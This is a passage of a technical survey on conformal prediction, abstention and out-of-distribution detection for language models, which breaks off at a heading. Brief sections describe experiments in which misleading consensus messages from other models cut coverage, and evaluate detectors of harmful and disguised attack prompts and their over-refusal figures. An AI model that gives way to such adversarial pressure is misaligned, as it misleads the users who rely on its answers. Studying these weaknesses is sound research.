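The recipe needs a score for every possible label. This is feasible for next tokens, and *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* applied the recipe to choosing the next word in 2023. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tried it on Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The sets contained the true token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens. Removing tokens that the model almost never uses reduced the average size to 142, and lowering the temperature as well reduced it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

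That last figure is less reliable than it looks because Kotla and Kotla chose the temperature using the calibration data, which the proof does not allow. At a still lower temperature, coverage fell to 72.3%, which shouldn't happen if the threshold is recomputed properly for each temperature. The sets are also not very informative about the answer. For "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located".

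A program can't score all 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies, so it has to build the prediction set from samples. If each sample is acceptable with probability p, the probability that none of the k samples is acceptable is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.05 and twenty samples, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. No threshold can lower that failure rate, because a threshold only decides which of the twenty samples to keep.

Coverage is easier to guarantee for numerical outputs. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws balls around sampled points, for instance when predicting taxi routes. If the samples miss the true value, calibration can increase the radius until the balls cover it, though the resulting sets are too big. Text has no useful equivalent, because a reply one word away from a sample may have the opposite meaning.

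### Sampling until the set is good enough

If p, the chance that a sampled reply is acceptable, were known and the same for every prompt, one could compute how many samples to draw. For a miss rate of 10% and p = 0.05, the number is log 0.1 / log 0.95, rounded up to 45. In practice p is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate a stopping rule in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their program draws replies one at a time, discards those that look poor or nearly repeat an earlier one, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The tests for quality, similarity and set confidence each have a threshold. An "admission function" decides whether a reply is acceptable.

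The method chooses thresholds by treating each combination as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a combination fails on 4 of 100 calibration prompts. If its true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 4 or fewer failures would be 2.4%, so the combination passes a test at the 5% level. With 5 failures, the probability is 5.8%, and it does not pass. Testing many combinations requires a stricter level. Ordinary conformal prediction is less demanding and would accept 9 failures in 100. The stricter test gives a stronger guarantee: for at least 95% of possible calibration sets, at least 90% of new prompts get a set of replies that includes an acceptable one.

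In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with up to 20 samples per prompt, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. But the guarantee is only that the set contains at least one acceptable reply, so a patient who receives five replies about her mole still has to work out which one to believe.

Some target miss rates are too low to achieve because the model's samples may not include a right answer. Shahrokhi and colleagues sampled 25 solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on competition mathematics. At least one solution was right for about 85% of the problems, so the lowest possible miss rate was about 15%. The method of Quach and colleagues returned no sets for targets below 20%, and worked for every problem only at targets of 25% or higher. The gap between 15% and 20% arose partly because the method's filters sometimes discard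 right answers.

Shahrokhi and colleagues instead estimate from the prompt how many samples the model will need, add a conformal correction, and abstain if the total exceeds the budget. The method can therefore abstain only on hard problems. However, their theorem counts an abstention as the set of all possible texts, which includes a right answer, so a program that always abstained would have 100% coverage. Coverage is therefore less informative than how often a user gets an actual set containing a right answer. At a target miss rate of about 10%, the better version of the method produced such a set for at least 45% of the questions on three of the datasets.

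Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the limit in advance by counting the calibration questions for which none of the K samples is acceptable and dividing by n + 1. With 150 such questions out of 1,000, the lowest feasible miss rate is 150/1,001, or about 15%. Their rule for choosing the threshold adds one to the count, so the guarantee applies only to target miss rates of at least 151/1,001.

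The experiments used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. Coverage met the target or came very close above the floor, but typically fell short below it. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less.

The floor also depends on the test for an acceptable reply. Li, Hu and colleagues accept a reply if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more. A stricter cutoff raises the floor, so loosening the cutoff makes the guarantee easier to meet without improving the replies.

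### Deleting claims until the rest are likely true

A set of alternative replies is awkward for a chatbot, which normally gives one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep the single reply and remove the parts most likely to be false. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains the procedure. A program splits the reply into claims and gives each a factuality score. Calibration requires replies whose claims someone has checked against a reference. Each reply's score is the highest score of any false claim in it, since the threshold must be at least that high to remove every false claim. The usual corrected quantile of these scores becomes the threshold for new replies.

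Suppose the reply to the patient contains four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and the last is the false statement about sunscreen. If the threshold is 0.75, the program deletes the last two claims, including a true one that may be the advice to see a doctor within two weeks.

The guarantee is that at least 90% of the shortened replies contain no false claims, again on average over calibration data and prompts. It applies to the whole reply, so it is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. An empty reply counts as having no false claims. How much text remains depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, and on how many false claims the model makes. If 91 of the 100 calibration replies have no false claims to begin with, the threshold is so low that the program deletes nothing.

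This method counts a claim as true only if the reference implies it, so a correct statement that the reference doesn't support counts as false. This errs on the safe side but deletes useful information. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) formalizes the reference as a set of true claims and extends the method to reasoning, where one step builds on another.

### Answering only some questions

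Another option is to withhold the whole reply when the model seems unsure. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the conformal quantile to an uncertainty score for the model's own answer, which avoids scoring other possible answers. If the clinic wants the chatbot to answer 60% of questions, the threshold guarantees an answer rate of at least 60% and less than 60% plus 1/(n + 1). This guarantee alone does not cover whether the answers are right.

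Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of given answers that are right. If the model is right on 50% of all questions, the threshold keeps 90% of its right answers, and the model answers 60% of questions, then 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 75% of the answers it gives are right. They report that an earlier abstention method bounds the joint probability of answering and being wrong. That probability is less useful because a chatbot that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a joint error rate of only 5%.

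The second bound, though, treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, so it is not strictly a finite-sample guarantee. With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of that estimate is 5 percentage points.

In tests on six datasets, the method averaged 75.0% correct among the questions it answered. It decides when to abstain using an uncertainty score based on how the model's internal representations change from layer to layer. With the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. The method's usefulness depends on this separation, because abstaining at random would leave the accuracy unchanged.

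The methods differ in what they promise and in who or what checks it:

| Method | What it guarantees | Average over | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues | The set contains an acceptable reply | New prompts, for most calibration sets | A match with a reference answer, word overlap with a human summary, or a classifier that compares X-ray reports |
| Shahrokhi and colleagues | The set contains an acceptable reply, or the program abstains | Calibration data and new prompts together | An exact match, or software tests for code |
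| Li, Hu and colleagues | The set contains an acceptable reply, if the target is above the floor | Calibration data and new questions together | A program that measures similarity to a reference |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | No remaining claim is false | Calibration data and new prompts together | A check of whether the reference implies each claim |
| Xu and colleagues | A minimum share of questions answered, with an approximate bound on accuracy | Calibration data and new questions together | Three models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 |

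Real coverage falls when the judge approves bad replies. Suppose the judge finds an acceptable reply in the set for 90% of prompts, but for 4% of all prompts, every reply it approved is bad. Real coverage is then 86%. The conformal proof does not account for these errors because it takes the judge's verdicts as data.

### Tokens in one text are not exchangeable

Guaranteeing coverage for each token does not guarantee the same coverage for a whole sentence. With 90% coverage per token, the chance that all twenty prediction sets in a twenty-token sentence contain the true token is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if misses are independent. If they are not, it can be anything from 0 to 90%. The Bonferroni correction guarantees 90% for the sentence regardless of dependence by dividing the permitted 10% error rate by twenty and calibrating each token at 99.5%. For a 400-token reply, the permitted error rate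 per token would be 0.025%, and the threshold would be finite only with at least 3,999 calibration examples.

A per-token coverage guarantee assumes that tokens are exchangeable, which would make "doctor a See" as probable as "See a doctor". Taking one token from each of many texts avoids this problem, but the calibration contexts are then passages that people wrote rather than the model's own output, with its errors. There is also no single true next token for the guarantee to cover.

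The usual fix is to treat each whole text as one data point. The order of the texts must then not matter, but the tokens within each text can depend on one another in any way. If each text is scored by its worst step, a threshold that covers that step also covers all the others. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into temporal logic formulas, gives its guarantee for the complete formula. It builds the prediction sets step by step, using only current and past information.

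### Prefixes and stages

A guarantee that applies only to a whole text can lead to discarding nine correct steps of an argument because the tenth is wrong. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) instead keep the steps before the first one that looks too risky. A separate model gives each step of a finished chain of reasoning a risk score, and the program cuts the chain at the first step whose score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the kept part, so it can't remove an error already included. With 99 calibration chains and a 5% target, the program takes the highest threshold at which no more than four of the kept parts contain an error, because (4 + 1)/100 = 5%.

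The guarantee is that the part kept from a new reasoning chain has at most a 5% chance of containing an annotated error, averaged over chains and calibration data. The error labels come from annotators, programs or other models. The guarantee does not cover the final answer, and a method that keeps none of the chain would also satisfy it.

At the 5% target, the method kept 97.2% of the steps on arithmetic problems and 81.6% on school mathematics problems. A rule that keeps either the whole chain or nothing kept 95.8% and 77.9%, though the difference on school mathematics is within the margin of error. Cheung and colleagues then gave the kept steps to four models and asked them to finish the solution. Accuracy was higher than with the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5.5 percentage points. It was lower in the other three, including both with Llama.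 When the kept steps included a wrong one from a chain with a wrong answer, the models did about 20 points worse than if they had seen only the question. The longest chains and the harder problems also tended to have more than the average share of errors.

In other applications, a user acts on intermediate results. In *COINS*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor diagnosing a skin disease, who first has the clinical features and may later order a biopsy. Each stage produces a set of possible diagnoses. If each stage has a 10% miss rate, the chance that at least one set misses the true diagnosis can exceed 10%. They want to keep that overall chance below 10%, so that the doctor can stop at any stage.

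The Bonferroni correction works here too, but it excludes fewer patients than the target miss rate allows when the same patients are hard to diagnose at both stages. Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and one new one. A 10% miss rate allows the program to exclude 10 of these 100, say the five with the highest scores at each stage. If three patients are in the top five both times, Bonferroni excludes only seven different people. COINS excludes five patients not already excluded at the first stage, for a total of ten. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the overall miss rate with COINS is exactly 10%, and its sets are never larger than Bonferroni's.

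This does not carry over directly to text generation. The patient has the same disease before and after the biopsy, and the number of stages is fixed. When a model writes a reply, each token changes which continuations are acceptable, so there is no constant answer that all the sets could contain.

### Drift across users and over time

Whole conversations may be exchangeable within one week at one clinic, but the mix of patients changes over time. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are in English and 20% in Spanish, and next month the shares are equal. Each English score gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each Spanish score a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the program takes the quantile of the weighted scores. The method needs the ratio of the new frequency to the old one for every kind of question. If no calibration questions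 were in Polish, no weighting can correct for Polish questions that arrive later. The distribution of scores for a given question must also stay the same.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show how that last condition can fail. They calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions at 90% coverage. Coverage fell to 74% when the models answered the same kind of questions after seeing messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Since the questions had not changed, every weight was 1, and the weighted method returned the same sets as the ordinary one. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage ranged from 61% for Qwen-7B to 90% for Gemma-9B.

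Treating the messages as part of the input turns the change into a shift in inputs. Correcting for that shift requires knowing how often each kind of message occurs, which an adversary can change at will. Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but by making the sets larger. For a combined predictor built from the four models, the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when the set has a single answer then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without misleading messages.

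Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not need to know how the data will change. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after every answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and γ is a step size. After a miss, αₜ falls and the next set is larger; after a success, αₜ rises slightly. Adding up the adjustments shows, without assuming exchangeability, that the average miss rate over T answers differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 9 percentage points after 1,000 answers and 0.9 after 10,000.

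For a chatbot, however, the method has two requirements that are hard to meet. Somebody has to find out after each reply whether the set contained an acceptable answer, and patients rarely report back. The proof also assumes that the program returns every possible answer once αₜ drops to zero, so that it cannot miss. A program that draws only twenty samples can't do that. If all twenty are wrong, αₜ keeps falling and the bound no longer holds, unless the program abstains and counts the abstention as a success.

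When the model's answers change later questions, the frequencies of those questions depend on the threshold, because the threshold affects the replies. For weighted conformal prediction, this means that the weights the clinic estimated from last month's conversations are out of date as soon as it changes the threshold. The adaptive bound still holds, because it depends only on the sequence of hits and misses, but it describes the questions that the model's own replies led to. If a patient receives false reassurance about her mole and then asks nine easy questions about sun cream, the recorded miss rate is one in ten, which meets the target.

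## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model that accepts any text?

Weighted conformal prediction could not correct for Polish questions when the calibration data contained none. A program that detected such questions could at least pass them to a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to detect such inputs by scoring each one and flagging those with scores beyond a threshold. Researchers first designed these scores for classifiers, with the training set as the reference. The right reference is much less clear for a chatbot that accepts any text.

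### Two scores for a classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the classifier's confidence, measured as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The lower the MSP, the more the input looks out-of-distribution.

The other common score uses the classifier's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes from the image. Engineers calculate the mean feature vector μ꜀ of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the features vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance between an input with features z and class c is

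(z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀),

and the distance to the nearest class is the OOD score. It measures each deviation relative to the usual spread. If the features of benign moles have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, a photograph 3 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 along the wide direction and 9 along the narrow one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures whether an input belongs to the training distribution. MSP measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training. As an example, they trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs, so the network's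 features for the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

MSP also flags some in-distribution inputs as out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so several labels may fit and a classifier may not give any of them a high probability. When Li and colleagues tested how well MSP and similar scores separate these photographs from ones of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

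They found the same problem in a language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a useless detector has an FPR95 of 95%. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but the FPR95 of its confidence scores was above 92% on two other datasets. This is partly a matter of definition, because one of the two, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, and a model that can do the task should be confident there too.

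Better scoring can remove only part of the error. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown classes, which a real detector could not do, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. On a hard set of unknown classes, that error was over 5% even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. This limit applies only to linear detectors, and a nonlinear one might find further differences. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unknown classes, and the best directions for one set of unknown images worked poorly for others.

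### Supplying examples of "anything else"

Adding an "other" class and training it on examples helps a classifier recognize some unknown inputs, but not all. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

A language model can write the out-of-distribution examples for text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), Abbas, Azmat and colleagues did this for a classifier of toxic comments and for one that detects a single category of harmful replies. Both then rejected every mathematics and programming problem in the tests. In two tests on other categories of harm from the same dataset as the harmful replies, FPR95 was 56% and 66%. Training on real examples of those other categories reduced it to 22% and 51%. Examples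 therefore help most when the unknown texts are about an entirely different subject, which is also when they are easiest to detect.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no algorithm can learn OOD detection in general from in-distribution examples alone, even if the in-distribution and OOD data never overlap. Any finite sample is compatible with too many pairs of distributions. Detection becomes learnable if the two distributions are separated by a known minimum distance. The algorithm can then accept every point within that distance of a training example, since no OOD point can be there, and with enough examples the accepted regions cover nearly all in-distribution data. Detection is also learnable if the distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

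It is hard to tell whether text meets either condition. The distance between two texts depends on how a program converts them into vectors, and changing a single word can make a harmless request dangerous.

### Why likelihood is not a simple substitute

A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every text x, but that probability alone is not enough to determine whether x is out-of-distribution (OOD). By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from some other distribution depend on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the model provides only the denominator.

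Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, with the in-distribution data centered at 0 and the OOD data at 2. The exact in-distribution density is the same at −2 and at 2, although a point at −2 is almost certainly in-distribution. A detector that uses this density has an AUROC of about 0.86, while one that flags large values of x reaches 0.92, the best possible. A badly wrong model of the data, centered far to the left of 0, would give lower density to larger values and so rank the points as the better detector does, which means that improving a model of the data can make it a worse detector.

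A highly probable text is also not necessarily typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this practically never happens. Typical sequences have about 60 heads, though each is less probable than 100 heads. A detector could therefore flag texts with unusually high probability as well as those with unusually low probability. Li and colleagues caution that typicality has several definitions, that these lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

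Ren and colleagues tested whether perplexity could detect unfamiliar inputs to a model trained to summarize BBC articles. They measured the perplexity of the summaries the model wrote, expecting it to be higher for unfamiliar articles. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, which is worse than chance, because these summaries typically had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". This stock sentence is useless as a summary but probably easy to predict token by token. Perplexity worked better on more distant material, with an AUROC of 0.909 for stories from Reddit and 0.851 for chat dialogues.

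### Comparing a text with the training data and with the web

Ren and colleagues' alternative applies the Mahalanobis distance to embeddings, the vectors that the network computes for each token. They average the vectors over a whole text. Because there are no classes, they fit a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the averages for the training texts. They then fit another to the averages for a large sample of web text and subtract the two distances:

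relative score = distance from the training texts − distance from web text.

The subtraction removes whatever makes a text unusual relative to both the training texts and web text. Suppose a long BBC article has a squared distance of 900 from the training texts and 950 from web text, while a chat has squared distances of 880 and 800. The plain distance ranks the article as more unusual. The relative scores are −50 for the article and 80 for the chat, which correctly ranks the chat as more unusual.

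On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the relative score had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.944 for the plain distance. When they scored the articles instead of the summaries, the subtraction mattered more and raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. An ordinary two-class classifier, trained to tell the embeddings of BBC articles from those of web text, did even better, at 0.997 for articles and 0.989 for summaries. Both methods get around the missing numerator in Bayes' rule by choosing a specific alternative, general web text. (Some certificates for generated text also rely on a likelihood ratio.)

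The relative score failed to identify legal texts as out-of-distribution. For a model that translates English into French, the AUROC was 0.389 on the inputs and 0.355 on the outputs, so legal texts looked more like the training data than the in-distribution test sentences did. They shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. They were also among the texts that the model translated best, so a user who wants a good translation would not want the program to reject them.

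### Deciding when to write

Ren and colleagues therefore also studied selective generation, in which the program shows an output only if it predicts that the output is good. Crowd workers rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. The τ between perplexity and the ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues, so perplexity was least useful for predicting quality on the material least familiar to the model.

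The two scores are complementary, and the simplest way to combine them is to add their percentile ranks. A summary at the 40th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for the relative score gets 135, and the program withholds the summaries with the highest totals. Over all four sources, the combined score had a correlation of τ = 0.415 with the ratings, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. On BBC articles alone, the combined score was no better than perplexity (0.250), and the relative score barely correlated with the ratings (0.053). Most of the improvement therefore comes from telling the sources apart, since the model wrote better summaries for some than for others.

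To evaluate such a rule, Ren and colleagues plotted the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. The combined score was best at almost every share. The program withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and almost no news summaries until the share passed 30%. In the translation test, legal texts were among the last withheld. Unlike conformal abstention, this procedure guarantees nothing about the outputs that remain.

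### Why averaging hides anomalies

Averaging the token embeddings discards information about individual tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens and each embedding has two numbers. In-distribution texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The OOD tokens are all far from the in-distribution ones, but every text's average is close to (0, 0), so no method that uses only the averages can separate the two groups.

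AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on a learned vector w. Each token with embedding z gets a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), where z·w is the dot product and β controls how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of an in-distribution text have dot products of 2 and −2. The token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, so the weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). In an OOD text, both dot products are 0, so the weights are equal and the average stays at (0, 0).

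The program pools all tokens in the training data the same way, which gives about (0.96, 0.96) in the example. It projects both averages onto w and squares the difference between the projections. The result is about 0 for in-distribution texts and 3.7 for OOD texts. The full method adds up these squared differences for many learned vectors. Training makes them small on in-distribution texts, with a penalty that keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero. It needs no OOD examples. When β = 0, all weights are equal, and with enough vectors the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

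Hofmann and colleagues repeated most of Ren and colleagues' tests. On the articles given to the summarization model, average FPR95 fell from 27.84% with the best earlier method, a neural network called Deep SVDD, to 4.67% with AP-OOD. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it fell from 74.20% to 12.88%. On the translation model's outputs, it fell only from 77.08%, with perplexity, to 70.37%, which means AP-OOD still accepted about seven in ten OOD translations.

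The translation tests are harder because they use single sentences, which differ less between sources than whole articles do. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One of the eight "out-of-distribution" sets is newstest2014, the standard test on which Ren and colleagues reported their own model's translation quality. On that set, AP-OOD had an FPR95 of about 94% on outputs and 95% on inputs, about the same as random guessing. Its AUROC was somewhat above chance, at 0.65 and 0.56. AP-OOD may have done poorly because newstest2014 differs little from the in-distribution data.

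Results for perplexity depend heavily on the model. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that it does worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.417. But on translations of computing texts it scored 0.913, whereas Ren and colleagues had found 0.343. Ren and colleagues' model had trained for twenty times as many steps, but it is not clear that this explains the reversal.

### The reference distribution of a general-purpose model

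All these experiments use a model trained for one task on a known dataset. Hofmann and colleagues define a text as OOD if its probability under the in-distribution data is below a threshold. They acknowledge that this distribution is ambiguous for a large language model, which is trained in several phases, often on data that its developer keeps secret.

If the pretraining data are the reference, very little text counts as out-of-distribution, because the data cover so much of the web. This choice also undermines the relative score. Ren and colleagues could use web text as the alternative because their model was specialized for BBC articles. If web text is also the reference, a text's distances from the reference and the alternative are nearly equal, so every text scores close to zero.

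The instructions and example replies used in later training are a narrower reference than the pretraining data. They may better reflect what the developer prepared the model for, but a model can often handle requests that resemble none of them. A clinic could instead use the messages it received last year as its reference. If none of those were in Polish, a question in Polish would be new relative to them, even though it would be ordinary relative to the pretraining data. Neither reference is wrong, so a report that a detector found "OOD inputs" means little unless it names the reference used.

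Even with an agreed reference, being unusual is different from being wrong or harmful. The clinic's chatbot could show each of these properties without the others:

| Property | Judged against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | Messages the chatbot normally receives | A patient pastes in a page of laboratory values and gets a routine, correct reply |
| Unusual output | Replies the chatbot normally writes | An ordinary question gets correct advice in rhyming verse |
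| Wrong output | The facts | An ordinary question gets a fluent reply with the wrong year for the invention of sunscreen |
| Harmful output | The effects on people | A routine request for test results gets an accurate reply, but the person asking is not the patient |

These properties can occur together, as in the useless copyright summaries. (In a long conversation, the model's own replies can also make its input unusual.) Two recent papers propose that one property predicts another, which is an empirical question.

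### Using OOD scores to find wrong answers

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two classifier scores to language models. It defines a hallucination as any factually incorrect response, so the scores are meant to detect wrong outputs, whether or not they are unusual.

The score that usually did better measures how close the model was to choosing a different token, and a low score suggests an error. At each step, the network computes a feature vector and a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature vector's distance to the boundary where another token would outscore the leading one is at least the gap between their raw scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the gap is 2 and the length is 4, the distance is at least 0.5. The program divides this lower bound by the distance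 between the feature vector and the average feature vector in the training data, then averages the results over alternative tokens and over all steps of the answer.

Usually only a model's developer can compute the average feature vector of its training data. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the raw scores of all tokens are as close to equal as possible, which they can calculate from the model's weights. For the three-billion-parameter Llama model in their main tests, this point is the origin.

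The tests used one set of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematics problems. With the Llama model, the new score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69, 0.76 and 0.76, compared with 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73 for perplexity. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new score reached 0.72, 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.62, 0.72 and 0.72 for perplexity. Semantic entropy did worse than the new score on all six combinations of model and question set, though it used only three samples per question. The new score needs only one answer per question and adds little computing time, but its advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

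This is a useful improvement for detecting errors, but it does not show that wrong answers are out-of-distribution. The questions came from ordinary benchmarks, and the method does not check whether they resemble the training data. The score measures the model's uncertainty between tokens. Li and colleagues criticize that kind of measure as a test of membership, but it is a reasonable test of correctness. Like semantic entropy, it can miss misconceptions that the model repeats with high confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity.

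### Treating harm as atypicality

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a link between unusual and harmful text. Guard models learn from examples of harm, so new kinds of attack may get past them. The proposed system, T3, learns only from safe text and flags whatever differs from it. That safe text consists of about 40,000 prompts from a mixture of public instruction collections.

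T3 converts each text into three vectors, one per embedding model, and computes four numbers from each vector. Two describe whether the text falls within the neighborhoods of safe reference texts, and the other two describe whether safe reference texts fall within the text's own neighborhood. A statistical model fitted only to safe texts combines the twelve numbers into a final score.

On six benchmarks of toxic and hateful text, the better version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.963 to 0.994. It scored highest on OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, with a reported FPR95 of 2.0%. But the safe texts came from the instruction collections, and the harmful ones came from each benchmark. A request to summarize a paragraph and an insult on social media differ in length, style and subject as well as in harm, so a detector could do very well just by distinguishing instructions from posts.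 Comparisons with specialized guard models on such data also favor T3, because guard models classify text by harm and gain nothing from differences in source.

The test batch may have helped too. T3 sets the size of a new text's neighborhood by its distance to the nearest other texts in the batch. Insults from one dataset resemble each other, so their neighborhoods are small and contain few safe reference texts. A chatbot that receives one insult among many ordinary messages would not have this advantage. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two numbers that depend on the batch, FPR95 rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35% on four test sets.

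It is also unclear which error their FPR95 measures. They define it as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, the reverse of the definition used so far. But the figures for OR-Bench, a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, do not fit their definition. The rates for the two versions of T3 are 22.17% and 25.17%, which equal 133/600 and 151/600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives either rate. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, they do not measure how often T3 blocks safe prompts, and they only weakly support the claim that it greatly reduces over-refusal.

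On the human-labeled part of WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labeled for harm, the better version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.888 and an FPR95 of 36.6%. This was the best result among the methods Ganguly and colleagues compared, but it was much worse than the results on OffensEval. This was not a clean test of harm either, because they counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if its content was benign, and again took the safe half from the instruction collections. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts from within WildGuardMix would have been more informative.

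In two other tests, the safe and harmful text came from the same source. One used OR-Bench, whose safe prompts look risky but are harmless. T3 used 3,500 of these prompts as its reference, and its two versions had AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.911. This is the best evidence that distance from well-chosen safe text can indicate harm, although the guard model Llama Guard 3 had a lower FPR95, at 14.8%. The other test used pairs of replies from a human preference dataset, treating the preferred reply as safe and the rejected one as harmful. Every method was close to chance, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to toxic material among the "safe" replies. A rejected reply may also just be the less helpful of the two, so this test is weak evidence about harm either way.

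T3 was weaker on some benchmarks of harmful requests, even with the difference in sources. On BeaverTails and XSTest, its two versions had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73, while the guard model DuoGuard reached 0.85 and 0.84. T3 reached 0.98 on 46 attack prompts disguised as a student's questions. But the safe prompts in that test came from a general instruction collection, so the result does not show whether T3 can tell a disguised attack from a real student's question.

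Typicality is more promising for keeping a narrow service on its subject. Nearly all the methods that Ganguly and colleagues tried, including older ones, worked well when the reference texts were mathematics problems and the other texts were about philosophy, literature or cooking. The clinic could use approved patient messages as its reference and reject requests for poems or computer code. That filter would not protect the test results, because a request for someone else's results can be worded exactly like a request for one's own.

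## What happens when each output becomes the next input?

During pretraining, a language model always continues human-written text, a procedure called teacher forcing, but in use it continues its own output. If the clinic's chatbot has begun "That mole is certainly harmless, so", it has to finish a sentence that a careful doctor would not have started. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

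Early studies disagreed about how much it matters that a model continues its own text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared models' continuations of human-written openings with their continuations of their own openings. The continuations of the models' own openings were somewhat worse, but the gap was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concluded that errors do accumulate and that perplexity fails to show it. A standard perplexity test scores human-written text, so the model never has to continue its own mistakes.

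### Bounds from imitation learning

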